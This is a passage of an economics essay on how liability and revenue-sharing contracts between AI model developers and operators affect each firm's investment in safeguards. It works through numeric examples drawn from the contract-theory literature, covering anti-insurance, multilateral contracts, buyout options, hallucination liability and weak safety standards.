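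The best contract in this model gives the agent as large a share as possible while leaving the principal just enough to supply the input. If the input becomes more expensive, the principal therefore needs a larger share. This is the opposite of what the formula for s* implies, again because the input is all-or-nothing. Requiring a guarantee also rules out some worthwhile projects. If each party has to spend 12 to produce a known output, the project is worth doing for any output above 24, but no contract can give both parties an acceptable guarantee unless the output is at least 48.

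Linear contracts can lose their advantage if the principal chooses between several inputs. In one of Carroll and Bolte's examples, giving the agent a constant share of two thirds guarantees the principal 8 after an expensive input and 8.5 after a cheap one, so a cautious principal chooses the cheap one. A contract that pays the agent a low flat wage when output is low removes this incentive. Constant shares become best again when the model adds enough uncertainty about the principal, for instance by letting the principal choose inputs that nobody foresaw. The case for a constant share is therefore strongest when neither company can list what the other might do, which seems to describe AI licensing.

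### Evidence from a laboratory, farms and franchises

Coricelli and Luini tested warranties on students at the University of Siena. Three students at a time bid for a durable good without knowing if its quality was high or low. The winner learned the quality and then chose, in each period, between good maintenance, which cost money, and bad maintenance, which was free. A high-quality good could last up to 10 periods with good maintenance and 8 with bad. A low-quality good could last up to 7 with good maintenance and 5 with bad. Any good could break earlier. The warranty lasted 0, 2, 3 or 5 periods and refunded the purchase price if the good broke within that time.

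| Quality of the good | Good maintenance with a warranty | Good maintenance without one |
|---|---|---|
| High | 84% | 80% |
| Low | 63% | 83% |

Buyers with a warranty took less care of low-quality goods, as the theory predicts, but almost the same care of high-quality goods. Coricelli and Luini's estimate of the warranty's overall effect on care was negative and far from statistically significant (p = 0.40). They conclude that a short warranty with full coverage worked best, but they judged this by how readily the goods sold, not by the total cost of failures and care. The experiment is modest evidence about buyers' care. It could not show whether a warranty makes a human seller build better products, because a machine put the goods up for sale.

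Most owners of low-quality goods still maintained them under a warranty, perhaps because a refund didn't cover everything they lost in a breakdown. Some people may also dislike taking advantage of others. Andreoni's *Satisfaction Guaranteed* found that a satisfaction guarantee with minor legal or reputational enforcement can let honest traders overcome moral hazard. It is less clear whether companies behave like these traders.

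Evidence from farming is a problem for the simple formula. From 1978, Operation Barga, a reform in West Bengal, let tenants register their contracts. Registered tenants were entitled to a minimum share of the crop and had some protection from eviction. Ghatak and Mookherjee report that two earlier studies found higher productivity after the reform, and that productivity rose even on farms whose tenants had apparently not registered.

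If landlords and tenants had already chosen s*, the rise should not have happened. An unregistered tenant could have demanded a lower fixed rent by threatening to register, but the pair would have had no reason to change the share, so neither would have worked differently. Ghatak and Mookherjee can explain the rise only by adding that tenants were poor. A landlord who can't collect a large fixed rent from a poor tenant takes a larger part of the crop instead, which leaves the tenant with less than s* and too little reason to work. The reform strengthened the tenants' bargaining position and raised their shares towards s*.

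This explanation requires cultivation to matter more than management, which they think it did because rice needed a lot of labour and the government was supplying seed and fertiliser. They test it only indirectly, by inferring what happened to shares from what happened to yields. Still, the result suggests that shares reflect wealth and bargaining power as well as the importance of each side's effort. A small operator that can't afford a fixed licence fee may likewise end up with a share that reflects its finances more than the importance of its safeguards. A cap on what it can pay causes further problems.

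Franchise data give the formula only partial support. In *Bilateral Moral Hazard and Profit-sharing Vertical Restraints*, Chaudey and Fadairo examine royalty rates and up-front fees across many industries in three European countries, and describe their estimates as "partly consistent" with double moral hazard. Bhattacharyya and Lafontaine observe that share contracts vary less between partners and over time than theories of optimal contracts suggest. They explain this by arguing that the gains from customising the terms can be very small, or even zero.

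The AI example partly supports them. Suppose a developer with k_D = 500 uses an equal split for every operator, including one whose effort is twice as expensive as its own. That operator's best share would be a third, but a half raises the total only from 38.3 to 38.75. A developer with thousands of operators might reasonably offer them all the same terms. Such a small difference also makes the theory hard to test, because the theory is compatible both with shares that follow the importance of effort and with shares that barely vary.

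### From frequent sales to rare harms

A franchise collects revenue every day, whereas a serious harm from an AI product may happen once in many years or never. In principle, this doesn't change the best share. If the harm were a hundred times less likely and a hundred times more costly, and the same spending still prevented the same expected loss, s* would be the same. But this assumes that both companies can pay their share of the loss, care only about the average outcome, and know how likely the harm is.

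The parties may well not know how much their effort changes the odds of harm. A franchise owner can see within months whether better service brings in more customers, but an operator may run a product for five years without a serious accident and wrongly conclude that its safeguards do little. Suppose that in the example with k = 500 the operator believes its effort prevents only a third as much harm as it really does. Under an equal split, it then makes a third of the effort it would make if it knew the true effect, and the total rises from 35 to about 39.4. Giving the operator a larger share to compensate would raise the total further. Because the operator responds weakly to any share, it is best to reduce its share to 0.3 and rely more on the developer, which brings the total down to 39.

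Reputation fills less of the gap when harms are rare. In Wehrt's analysis, it works best against faults that customers discover soon after buying, and less well against those that take a long time to appear.

The operator's share of revenue can also discourage safeguards that its share of losses is meant to encourage. Suppose that an age check would reduce sales by 10 and expected harm by 12. The two parties together would gain from adopting it. But an operator that keeps 80 per cent of the revenue and bears half of the loss would give up 8 to save 6, so it would not adopt the check. If it bore 80 per cent of the loss as well, it would save 9.6 and adopt it. For safeguards that reduce sales, the two shares should therefore be close, even if a different share of the loss would be better for the rest of the operator's effort. If the royalty rate is copied from software licensing and lawyers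 negotiate the indemnity separately, the shares are unlikely to be close.

Large, rare losses also give a company more opportunity to gamble. *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2018) studies an agent that can add risk to its results at no cost and without changing the average. A linear contract gives a risk-neutral agent no reason to do this, because its pay changes in proportion to its results. This works only if the operator's share applies to the largest losses too. If its payments are capped at 20, it can save money by accepting a small chance of a disaster in exchange for fewer minor incidents.

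Finally, the parties can share a loss only if it is discovered. de Janvry and Sadoulet (2007), in *Optimal share contracts with moral hazard on effort and in output reporting*, design contracts for a tenant who can both work too little and under-report the harvest. Under the best contract they find, the tenant still works somewhat too little and hides some of the harvest. Royalties can also be under-reported, but steady sales leave payment records that the other party can check. An operator, by contrast, may be the only party that knows a harm has happened, and the larger its share of the loss, the more it gains by not reporting it.

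## Payments to third parties, contracts across operators and buyout options

In the all-or-nothing example, both companies maintain their safeguards if each must pay 60 after a harm. The victims receive 100 of the 120, and the remaining 20 goes to an outsider. Neither company can get the 20 back, because it would then have less than 60 at stake.

### Selling the right to the extra payment

Paying the outsider costs the companies less than it seems to, because they can sell the right to the payment in advance. When both companies act, a harm occurs in one period out of ten, so they pay the outsider 2 on average. The outsider should be willing to pay nearly 2 for that right.

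| Expected cost | Developer | Operator | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Payments after a harm | 6 | 6 | −2 |
| Payment in advance | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Total | 17 | 17 | 0 |

The two companies' costs add up to 34, which is the first best.

Cooter and Porat (2001), in *Anti-Insurance*, work this idea out for contracts in general. An insurer collects a premium and pays after a loss, so the insured party has less at stake. An anti-insurer pays first and collects after a loss, so the parties to the contract have more at stake. In their example, a seller's performance is worth 100 to a buyer, and the buyer can raise the chance of performance from 0.7 to 0.9 by giving help that costs 5. Under an ordinary contract, the seller pays damages of 100 if it fails, so the buyer ends up with 100 either way and has no reason to help. If the buyer sells the right to damages to an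 outsider, a failure costs the buyer 100 and the seller 100. The buyer now helps, because spending 5 saves it 20 on average. The three parties can divide the gain of 15 through payments in advance.

The same method works when effort varies by degree, but the sums are larger because each company must then bear the whole loss. With k = 500, the outsider receives 100 after a harm and pays 10 in advance.

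Cooter and Porat also describe a version in which the outsider pays when things go well. In the licensing example, the two companies could pay the outsider 18 in advance and receive 20 back if no harm occurs. Their incentives would be the same as before, but a small toymaker would have to pay 50 instead of 60 after a disaster.

A single operator has little reason to sign any of these contracts. In Cooter and Porat's example, a car manufacturer builds the same transmission for every buyer, so one buyer's anti-insurance hardly affects the transmission's quality. Each buyer would like to keep the right to damages while all the others give it up. Cooter and Porat conclude that a manufacturer may have to make anti-insurance a compulsory term of sale. A developer that trains one model for thousands of operators would probably have to do the same.

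They expect anti-insurance to work best when the loss is small compared with the parties' wealth, there are enough sales for the outsider to estimate the odds, and circumstances are stable. Stability is hard to ensure with AI. If the developer replaces the model during the contract, the outsider may have bought a claim on a different risk from the one it priced. The two companies might also put off a useful change, or make a useless one, because of how it affects the outsider's claim.

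### Hidden harms and bribes

The companies now share an interest in hiding a harm from the outsider, because they pay 100 instead of 120 if they settle quietly with the victims.

This weakens their incentives before any harm has happened. If both companies expect to settle every harm quietly, each has only 50 at stake, so neither maintains its safeguards and the total cost goes back up to 50. If they expect to hide half of all harms, the payment to the outsider must rise from 20 to 40 to restore their incentives, but the larger payment also doubles what they save by hiding a harm.

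Cooter and Porat treat this as one of the hardest problems for their proposal. They point out that paying someone to withhold a report would be illegal, and suggest that the outsider could pay for reports, inspect the seller's accounts and refuse to deal again with anyone who cheats. How well these measures work would depend on how easily the harm can be hidden. FoloToy could not have hidden what its bear said about knives, because a consumer group bought one and published its answers. A bank that uses a model to assess loans might be able to hide a fault for much longer.

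The outsider can also collude with one company against the other. Cooter and Porat consider an outsider that secretly agrees not to collect from the seller. The buyer then gives up its damages, wrongly believing that the seller has a strong reason to be careful. Cooter and Porat recommend choosing an outsider with a reputation to lose, such as a consumer organisation.

A further objection is that the outsider's own interests create a moral hazard, which can stop the scheme from working. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984) make this argument in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking* to explain why firms rely much more on active monitoring than on schemes like this one, even though such schemes would save the cost of supervision.

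The licensing example shows how easily this could happen. Suppose the outsider offers the operator 1 to switch off its filters, without the developer's knowledge. The operator saves 12 on safeguards and expects to pay 12 more for harms, so its net gain is the bribe of 1. The outsider's expected receipts rise by 0.2 × 20 = 4, for a net gain of 3 after the bribe. The developer's expected payments rise by 12.

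Larger penalties make the problem worse. If each company pays 70 after a harm, the operator needs a bribe of at least 2 to switch off its filters, but the outsider now gains 8 when the filters are off. Together, the operator and the outsider bear only the part of the loss that the developer doesn't. The developer must bear at least 60 to be careful, so the other two bear at most 40, which is too little to make the operator's safeguards worth their cost to the pair. If the outsider is a single party that can make secret deals, no choice of payments in this example removes the temptation.

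Gaynor (1989), in *The presence of moral hazard in budget breaking*, identifies when such cheating is possible and designs a payment scheme that removes the incentive for it. In the licensing case, a simpler precaution would be to send the money to a recipient unlikely to offer bribes, such as a charity. If the charity pays nothing in advance, the companies' total cost rises to 36, still below the 42 they could reach by sharing alone.

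There are precedents for paying a charity, though not all are encouraging. Cooter and Porat mention hatters who agreed to close on Sundays and to pay an orphans' asylum $100 for any breach. When one opened anyway, the asylum sued, but in 1861 the court dismissed the case because it did not believe the hatters had meant to make a donation. Arbitrators in the diamond trade, however, sometimes order a party in breach to give to charity as well as compensate the other side. A developer and an operator would therefore do better to name an arbitrator and say explicitly that the charity may claim.

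### Paying the other operators

A developer usually has many operators, and each can act as a third party to the others' contracts. The closest published model comes from information security, where a firm hires a provider to help protect its computers. *Bilateral Liability-Based Contracts in Information Security Outsourcing* (Hui, Ke and colleagues, 2019) gives the retailer Target as an example. Target lost more than 100 million customer records in 2013, apparently after failing to act on an alert about the attack from its vendor FireEye.

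Lee, Geng and Raghunathan (2013), in *Contracting Information Security in the Presence of Double Moral Hazard*, show that the usual contract in this industry, in which the provider refunds part of the client's loss after a breach, cannot get efficient effort from both sides. It fails for the same reason as other ways of sharing the loss. They also find that adding a payment to a third party after a breach does not solve the problem.

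This result is consistent with the arithmetic for anti-insurance because the outsider in their model pays nothing in advance. Advance payment matters when effort comes in degrees. With k = 500, an equal split of the loss costs the two companies 35 in total. If each company instead bears the full 100 and an outsider keeps the extra 100, both make the first-best effort, but their total cost is 40 because they expect to give away 10, so they would rather not sign. If the outsider pays 10 in advance for its claim, their cost falls to 30 and they gain by signing. The negative result therefore applies to money that leaves the companies for good. It also depends on effort being variable, because with all-or-nothing safeguards the companies would accept an unreturned payment of 2 to reduce their total from 42 to 36.

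Lee and colleagues propose a multilateral contract, in which payments depend on breaches at several clients. When one of two clients is breached, the provider pays the full loss to the other. The breached client gets nothing for its own loss, so it has every reason to take care. The provider has the same incentive because it pays in full for each breach. With more clients, the provider divides the payment for each breach among all the other clients. The money stays among the provider and its clients, and the fixed fees can account for what each client expects to receive.

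In the licensing example, suppose a developer supplies two toymakers and works separately on each account. After a harm at the first toymaker, the developer and that toymaker each pay 60, of which 100 goes to the victims and 20 to the second toymaker. After a harm at the second, the toymakers' roles are reversed. Each toymaker then expects to pay 12 for safeguards and 6 for its own harms, and to receive 2 from the other's harms, for a net cost of 16. The developer expects to pay 18 for each toymaker, so the total expected cost is 34 per toymaker.

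The second toymaker now gains from the first one's accidents, so the bribery problem returns, but it shrinks quickly as the number of operators grows. Suppose there are 101 operators and each company pays 61 after a harm. The surplus of 22 is divided among 100 operators, so a single operator gains only 0.044 if another switches off its safeguards, while the bribe would have to be at least 0.2. At least five operators would have to act together to profit. But an operator that gains so little from a harm elsewhere also has little reason to look for one, so the developer and the operator involved may find it easier to hide the harm.

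The payments have to change if one client's carelessness endangers the others. Hui and colleagues describe an attack in South Korea in March 2013, in which intruders used stolen accounts at the security company AhnLab to spread malicious software to its other clients. In such cases, a multilateral contract requires the client that suffers the breach to pay the others as well as bear its own loss. AI operators might need a similar term if an attacker could practise on a badly guarded product and then use the same prompts on other products.

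The developer's work on the model differs from the security provider's work because a single improvement to the model can protect all of the operators at once. Suppose that one set of safeguards, costing the developer 12, reduces the probability of harm by 0.2 at both toymakers. If each toymaker bears 65 per cent of its own losses, maintaining its own safeguards saves it 13. The developer bears the other 35 per cent, so its safeguards save it 7 at each toymaker, or 14 in all. Ordinary two-party contracts are then enough to make the developer and both toymakers maintain their safeguards.

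With a hundred toymakers, the developer would need to bear only 0.6 of each loss of 100. Having more operators helps in this way only when safeguards are all-or-nothing. When effort comes in degrees, more operators make further work on the model more valuable, and a developer that bears only part of the losses still stops that work too soon.

### An option to hand over the liability

*Resolving Double Moral Hazard Problems with Buyout Agreements* (Demski and Sappington, 1991) studies a contract that lets the principal force the agent to buy the enterprise at a price they fixed in advance. The principal sees the agent's effort before deciding, but could not prove it in court.

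In the licensing example, what changes hands is a liability, so the payment runs the other way. Suppose the developer is responsible for the whole loss at first, but can make the operator responsible for all of it by paying the operator 25. Events happen in this order:

1. The operator decides whether to put its safeguards in place.
2. The developer sees what the operator has done, and either keeps the liability or hands it over.
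3. The developer decides whether to maintain its own safeguards.

A developer maintains its safeguards if it keeps the liability, because they cost 12 and save it 20, but not if it has handed the liability over.

| What the operator did | Developer's cost if it keeps the liability | Developer's cost if it hands it over | Developer's choice | Operator's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put safeguards in place | 12 + 10 = 22 | 25 | Keeps it | 12 |
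| Did nothing | 12 + 30 = 42 | 25 | Hands it over | 50 − 25 = 25 |

The operator therefore puts its safeguards in place. It could instead have waited and added them after receiving the liability, but that would have cost it 12 + 30 − 25 = 17, which is also more than 12. Both companies act, the total is 34, and no money goes to an outsider.

This works because the two companies face the loss at different times. When the operator makes its choice, the developer's cost can rise from 22 to at most 25, so the operator bears nearly all the cost of its own neglect. The developer holds the whole liability when it makes its choice.

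If the developer cannot see the operator's safeguards, the option loses its value because the operator does best to wait. Waiting saves the operator 12 if the developer keeps the liability. If the developer hands it over, the operator can add its safeguards then and be no worse off than if it had added them at the start. The developer expects this and hands the liability over at once, so only the operator acts and the total is 42.

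An imperfect view of the operator may not be enough either. At a price of 25, the developer keeps the liability only if it is at least 85 per cent sure that the safeguards are in place. A price of 29 lowers that threshold to 65 per cent but also reduces the operator's penalty for doing nothing.

A further difficulty with AI products is that some safety work continues after launch. An operator tests a toy bear on children's odd phrasings before launch, so the developer can judge that work once and then decide whether to exercise the option. But the operator can stop reading flagged conversations at any time, including the day after the option expires. For safeguards like this, the developer would need to keep checking and the option would have to stay open.

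### Renegotiating the option

Edlin and Hermalin (2000), in *Contract Renegotiation and Options in Agency Problems*, object that the parties can renegotiate instead of carrying out the threat. Suppose the operator's safeguard is testing, which it can do only before launch, and the option price is 35. An operator that skips testing expects to receive the liability at a net cost of 50 − 35 = 15, which is more than the 12 that testing costs, so the threat appears to work.

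But once the operator has skipped the testing, handing over the liability is wasteful, because the developer would drop its own safeguards and the total would rise from 42 to 50. The companies can save 8 if the operator pays the developer to keep the liability. If they split this saving equally, the operator's cost falls from 15 to 11, which is less than the cost of testing, so an operator that foresees the deal skips the testing.

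In this example, a lower price solves the problem. At 25, skipping the testing costs the operator at least 17 even if it captures the whole saving, because the developer can always hand over the liability for 25 and will not accept a worse deal. The option survives renegotiation if the price is below 30, but the price also has to be above 22, or the developer would hand over the liability even to a careful operator. Near the bottom of this range, the developer loses almost nothing by handing the liability to a careful operator, so it could plausibly threaten to do so to obtain a higher fee. To set the price, the companies need to know the costs and probabilities fairly well, and they rarely will for a new AI product.

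### What is left when the safeguards are invisible

A buyout option doesn't help a developer that has released its model's weights or that cannot tell whether anyone reads the flagged conversations. Payments to outsiders or to other operators can still work, because they depend only on whether a harm occurs. Payments spread over many operators look more promising than payments to outsiders, because no operator would gain from bribing another and the money stays among the companies.

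Existing security outsourcing contracts give reason for caution. Hui and colleagues found no third-party arrangements in contracts from eight providers, including IBM, Verizon and BT. They think such arrangements are hard to negotiate, particularly when the provider has to compensate someone uninvolved in the incident. The refunds were also tiny. Dell SecureWorks, for example, offered a thirtieth of the monthly charge, which is probably far less than the share of a serious loss that a provider would need to bear.

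Hui and colleagues find that when a cap limits what the provider can owe, no contract they study reaches the first best, but two-party contracts do better than multilateral ones. In the simpler two-party contract, the provider compensates the client only if the client's effort reached a set level. The provider still does too little because of the cap, but it can use this condition to hold the client to the effort that is best in those circumstances. A multilateral contract has no such condition, so the client considers only its own benefit when choosing its effort. This comparison assumes that somebody can verify the client's effort after a breach, perhaps from a log. If an operator's work leaves no trace, the multilateral contract is still the better choice, provided that harms become known and both companies can pay their 60.

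## When one party's care replaces or reinforces the other's

In the examples so far, each company's safeguards prevented the same amount of harm whatever the other company did, but real safeguards often interact. OpenAI can train its model not to tell a child where to find matches, and FoloToy can filter out the same answer before the bear says it. If the training works, the filter has less to catch. Safeguards like these are substitutes, meaning each prevents less harm when the other is in place.

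Two safeguards are complements when each prevents more harm with the other in place. FireEye's alert did not protect Target because Target did not act on it, and a response team would have been just as useless without an alert. Similarly, a developer might build a cautious mode for young users, but it would help only if the toymaker passed on the user's age.

When effort is continuous, the two parties' efforts are substitutes if ∂²P/∂e_O∂e_D is positive, because more effort by the developer then makes additional effort by the operator less effective. They are complements if it is negative.

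| | Overlapping layers | Original example | Useful only together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of each company's safeguards | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Probability of harm if neither, one or both act | 0.5, 0.2, 0.08 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 |
| Total cost if neither, one or both act | 50, 28, 24 | 50, 42, 34 | 50, 62, 34 |
| Operator's share of the loss at which both can act | None | None | 0.3 to 0.7 |

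### Overlapping layers

Suppose each company can add a layer of protection that costs 8 and stops 60 per cent of the harms that would otherwise get through. One layer reduces the probability of harm from 0.5 to 0.2, and a second reduces it to 0.08. The second layer reduces expected harm by 12 and costs only 8, so the two companies should add both layers.

Under an equal split of the loss, a company saves 15 by adding the only layer but just 6 by adding a second one. Exactly one company therefore adds a layer, and the total is 28 instead of the 24 it would be if both did. The contract does not determine which company acts. The one that does expects to pay 18 and the other 10, so each would prefer the other to act.

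If they can't agree on who acts, each has to guess what the other will do. If each adds its layer with a probability of seven ninths, neither can gain by changing its behaviour, and there is about a 5 per cent chance that the product has no protection. The average total is 26.7, lower than when they agree on who acts, because they often both act.

An unequal split removes the ambiguity, because an operator that bears more than two thirds of the loss will add its layer whatever the developer does, and the developer will not add its own. The total is still 28. To get both layers, each company would need about 67 at stake, so they would need a contract that has them pay an outsider a total of about 33 after each harm.

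These figures assume that the second layer catches what the first one missed as often as it catches anything else. But two filters trained on similar data will probably miss many of the same prompts. If the second layer reduces the probability of harm by less than 0.08, it isn't worth 8 even to the two companies together, so the idle company isn't shirking.

### Safeguards that work only together

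Suppose that safeguards cost each company 12 and reduce the probability of harm from 0.5 to 0.1, but only if both companies maintain them. Under an equal split, a company that expects the other to act reduces its own expected loss by 20 if it acts too, which is more than the cost of 12. Sharing the loss can therefore achieve the first best, although it failed in the original example with the same costs and final probability. A smaller share of the loss is now enough to motivate each company because the whole benefit disappears if either one stops.

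Unfortunately, both companies doing nothing is also an equilibrium, because a company that acts alone spends 12 and saves nothing. Under an equal split, safeguards are worth paying for only if a company thinks the other is at least 60 per cent likely to act.

Larger payments after a harm reduce how confident each company must be that the other will act, but they don't remove the problem. Even if each company had to pay 100, it would still need to think the other at least 30 per cent likely to act. If acting alone doesn't change the chance of harm, no payment that depends only on harm can give a company a reason to act alone.

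Conversation may be enough, though, because a company that plans to stay idle gains nothing by persuading the other to act, and so has no reason to lie about its plans. But when layers overlap, each company benefits from the other's work whatever it does itself, so it has a reason to claim that it will do nothing.

When the two companies' efforts are complements, verifying one company's safeguards also solves the problem. If the contract can force the developer to act, the operator has its own reason to follow. It may therefore make sense to spend the whole verification budget on the company whose work is easier to prove.

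### The order of moves

Developers train models before operators deploy them, but this order matters only if the operator can see what the developer did. If it can't, it has to guess, just as it would if both companies acted at the same time.

With overlapping layers, the developer has an advantage if it moves first and the operator can see its choice. Under an equal split, it can skip its layer, knowing that the operator will then spend 8 to save 15. With complements, a visible first move helps both companies. Once the operator sees that the developer has done its part, it does best to do its own, and the developer knows this when it decides, so the equilibrium in which neither acts disappears.

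Publishing safety test results can therefore help or hurt safety. If an operator learns that a model already refuses dangerous requests, it may drop a filter that was still worth having. But if the operator's own safety work is useful only with a well-trained model, the same results give it a reason to start that work.

The assumption of a fixed and visible first move fits released weights most closely. It fits a hosted model less well because the developer can respond to what the operator does, and the operator may not notice when the developer becomes less careful.

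### An accurate model or a careful user

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) studies a developer that privately invests in a model's accuracy and an operator that can check the model's recommendations. It compares rules on who compensates the victims. If the companies can't contract around such a rule, making the operator liable is like setting the operator's share of the loss at 1, and making the developer liable is like setting it at 0.

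Their model can describe a clinic deciding whether to give a treatment. With the numbers they use for one chart, the clinic earns 4 by giving it. The treatment is unsuitable in 30 per cent of cases, and giving it then causes 20 of harm to the patient and 4 of reputational damage to the clinic. Treating everyone would therefore do more harm than good.

The model's accuracy is the probability that its recommendation is based on sound information. When the recommendation isn't, the model is hallucinating and is right only half the time. The clinic can spend 0.2 to check a favourable recommendation. The check detects 80 per cent of hallucinations and never raises a false alarm.

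If the clinic pays for harm, it checks exactly when the total benefit of checking, counting everyone affected, exceeds the total cost. With these numbers, it won't act on the model's advice if accuracy is below about 0.14. It checks favourable recommendations when accuracy is between 0.14 and 0.89, and follows them unchecked when accuracy is higher. But the developer invests nothing, because the clinic can't see the investment and so won't pay more for the model because of it. The developer can't use a high price to signal accuracy either, because a more accurate model doesn't cost more to supply to each customer.

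If the developer pays for harm, it invests, because each error costs it money. The clinic then risks only damage to its reputation, an expected loss of at most 1.2 against earnings of 4, so it follows every favourable recommendation without checking.

Under a third option, which De Chiara and colleagues call conditional liability, the developer pays only if the clinic has checked. The results below come from their formulas, with the accuracy of the freely available technology set at 0.5. Joint profit is what remains after subtracting all harm, including harm to patients.

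| Who pays for harm | What the clinic does | Accuracy | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Checks | 0.50 | 1.12 |
| Developer | Follows the model unchecked | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Developer, if the clinic proves that it checked and found no fault | Checks | 0.53 | 1.19 |
| Developer, if the clinic proves only that it checked | Checks but ignores the result | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| First best | Checks | 0.64 | 1.33 |

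Clinic liability works better than developer liability here because checking takes little effort and catches most hallucinations. Once baseline accuracy is above about 0.65, developer liability works better. De Chiara and colleagues prove more generally that operator liability can be better than developer liability only if it leads to useful checking, and that developer liability is always better when the baseline technology is accurate enough. A contract that suits the current model may therefore be wrong for a more accurate successor.

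The effect of liability also depends on how risky the activity is. If the treatment were unsuitable in fewer than one case in six, the clinic would follow favourable recommendations without checking them, whoever was liable. Making the developer liable would then improve the recommendations' accuracy without making the clinic any less careful.

Conditional liability does best in the table because both parties make some effort, but the developer's extra effort is small. The clinic's checks catch 80 per cent of the hallucinations that the developer would otherwise pay for, so they remove 80 per cent of its reason to prevent them. At higher accuracy, conditional liability can fail altogether, because the clinic may find checking no longer worthwhile and accept the liability instead, which leaves the developer with no reason to invest.

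The contract also has to specify what the clinic must prove. If the clinic only has to prove that it checked, it will spend 0.2 to get the record and go ahead even when the check has exposed a hallucination. This is the worst arrangement in the table. A log showing that an employee opened the output would support only this weak clause. A clinic with more reputation to lose would act on the result whether or not it could prove it.

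An ordinary split of the loss gives a compromise between the clinic's checking and the developer's investment. If the clinic could see the model's accuracy, no compromise would be necessary. The clinic would pay more for a more accurate model, as firms do in Tsoy's model, and making the clinic fully liable would achieve the first best.

Some developers already accept liability voluntarily. Microsoft has promised to protect paying customers who are sued for copyright infringement over material its AI software generates. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that this promise could both encourage customers to use the software and commit Microsoft to investing more in avoiding infringement. By the same reasoning, it might also give customers less reason to check what they publish.

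### How improvements can make things worse

Better technology can reduce the joint profit when the developer is liable. A clinic with a valuable reputation still checks an unreliable model, but it stops too early as accuracy improves, because the developer pays for the harm to patients. If the damage to its reputation were 20 instead of 4, the clinic would stop checking when accuracy reached 0.83, although checks are worth their cost up to about 0.96. The joint profit, excluding the developer's investment, falls from 2.07 to 1.67 as accuracy passes 0.83. Free research from a university could push a model past that point.

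Better checking can also leave the pair worse off. If the clinic's checks catch 90 per cent of hallucinations instead of 80 per cent, the developer benefits half as much from preventing one. It makes sense for the developer to reduce its effort somewhat, since the clinic will catch more of the errors. But the developer may have to choose between a model so accurate that nobody checks it and a cheaper one that the clinic does check. It considers only its own liability and investment costs, not what the clinic would gain from the more accurate model, so it can choose the cheaper model even when the more accurate one would be better for the pair.

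Even a clinic's stronger concern for its reputation can make the model less accurate. A clinic with more to lose won't follow the model unless it expects high accuracy. If it doubts that the developer has enough reason to reach that level, it won't use the model, and the developer then has no reason to invest. These results can occur under particular conditions, and they don't imply that better technology or more careful users usually do harm.

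All of this assumes that the operator estimates accuracy correctly. In *Advisory algorithms and liability rules*, Obidzinski and Oytana (2022) study a similar pair in which the operator may overestimate the algorithm. A manufacturer chooses the algorithm's quality, and a human operator chooses how much effort to put into its own judgment. In the clinic example, a clinic that wrongly believed accuracy to be 0.9 would stop checking even if it bore the whole loss, and making it liable would not correct the mistake.

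### A weak standard for the operator alone

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models an operator that sees the developer's work before acting. The paper examines what happens when a regulator sets minimum safety standards for one or both companies.

In the simplest example, safety starts at 0. The developer raises it first, and the operator can then raise it further. Each company's cost is the square of its own increase. The product earns revenue equal to its final safety, and the companies share that revenue equally.

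Each company receives 0.5 for every unit of safety it adds, so each adds 0.25. Final safety is 0.5, and each company's payoff is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25² = 0.1875. In the first best, each would add 0.5, safety would be 1, and each payoff would be 0.25. As with the equal split when k was 500, each company makes half the efficient effort and the pair gets three quarters of the possible gain. The two models have the same form, with revenue in place of avoided losses.

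Suppose a regulator now requires the operator to ensure that the finished product has a safety level of at least 0.49. The product is already safer than that, but the rule lowers its safety to 0.49 because the developer stops investing. The operator must then supply all 0.49 or leave the market. Supplying it costs the operator 0.2401 and brings in revenue of 0.245, so the operator stays for a payoff of 0.0049. The developer receives 0.245 without investing, which is more than the 0.1875 it earned before the rule.

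Any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the developer stop investing, and safety then falls to the level the standard sets, so the weaker the standard within this range, the more safety falls. A standard below 0.375 has no effect, and one above 0.5 raises safety but leaves the operator worse off.

| Minimum standard | Developer's investment | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Operator's payoff |
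|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 for the operator | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| 1 for the operator | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the operator | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The table keeps the revenue split equal. In their proof for the 0.49 standard, Laufer and colleagues instead let the companies choose a new split that maximises their joint payoff after the regulator announces the rule. The developer's share rises to about 0.88, which brings its investment to 0.245, almost as much as without the rule. Safety still falls to 0.49, but the developer's payoff is now about 0.37 and the operator's is zero.

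Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some weak standard for the operator backfires whenever both companies receive part of the revenue. The range of standards that backfire is narrower when the developer's share is small, because the developer then gives up less by investing. If it received a fifth of the revenue in this example, only standards between 0.45 and 0.5 would backfire.

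In a later version, Laufer and colleagues let both companies invest in performance as well as safety. Weak standards still backfire if the companies would have invested in both performance and safety without a rule, but standards that apply only to the developer don't backfire. If customers don't reward safety at all, the companies invest nothing in it without a standard, so a standard can't reduce that investment. This may be the case for harms that fall on strangers.

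Laufer wrote about the research for Fast Company Middle East before it appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Laufer argues there that if rules apply only to a company that builds an application for clinical notes, that company puts more effort into safety and the developer may put in less, so the product could end up no safer.

The wording of the standard matters because the standard applies to the finished product, including the developer's contribution. Without a standard, the operator adds 0.25 whatever the developer has done, so the two efforts are neither substitutes nor complements. When the standard binds, the operator must make up for whatever the developer leaves out, which makes the efforts perfect substitutes.

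A standard for the operator's own contribution doesn't have this effect. If the operator had to add at least 0.3, the developer would still invest 0.25 and safety would rise to 0.55. So a contract that requires the operator to run a filter and review a set number of conversations is less likely to weaken the developer's care than one that sets a maximum failure rate for the whole product.

### Standards as a commitment, and the proof they require

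With standards of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the finished product, both companies earn more than they would without any rule. They would like to promise each other this much effort, but each gains by doing less, whatever the other does. For example, if the developer invests 0.5 and the operator adds only 0.25, the operator's payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.3125 and the developer's falls to 0.125. Without enforcement, both companies do less and each company's payoff returns to 0.1875.

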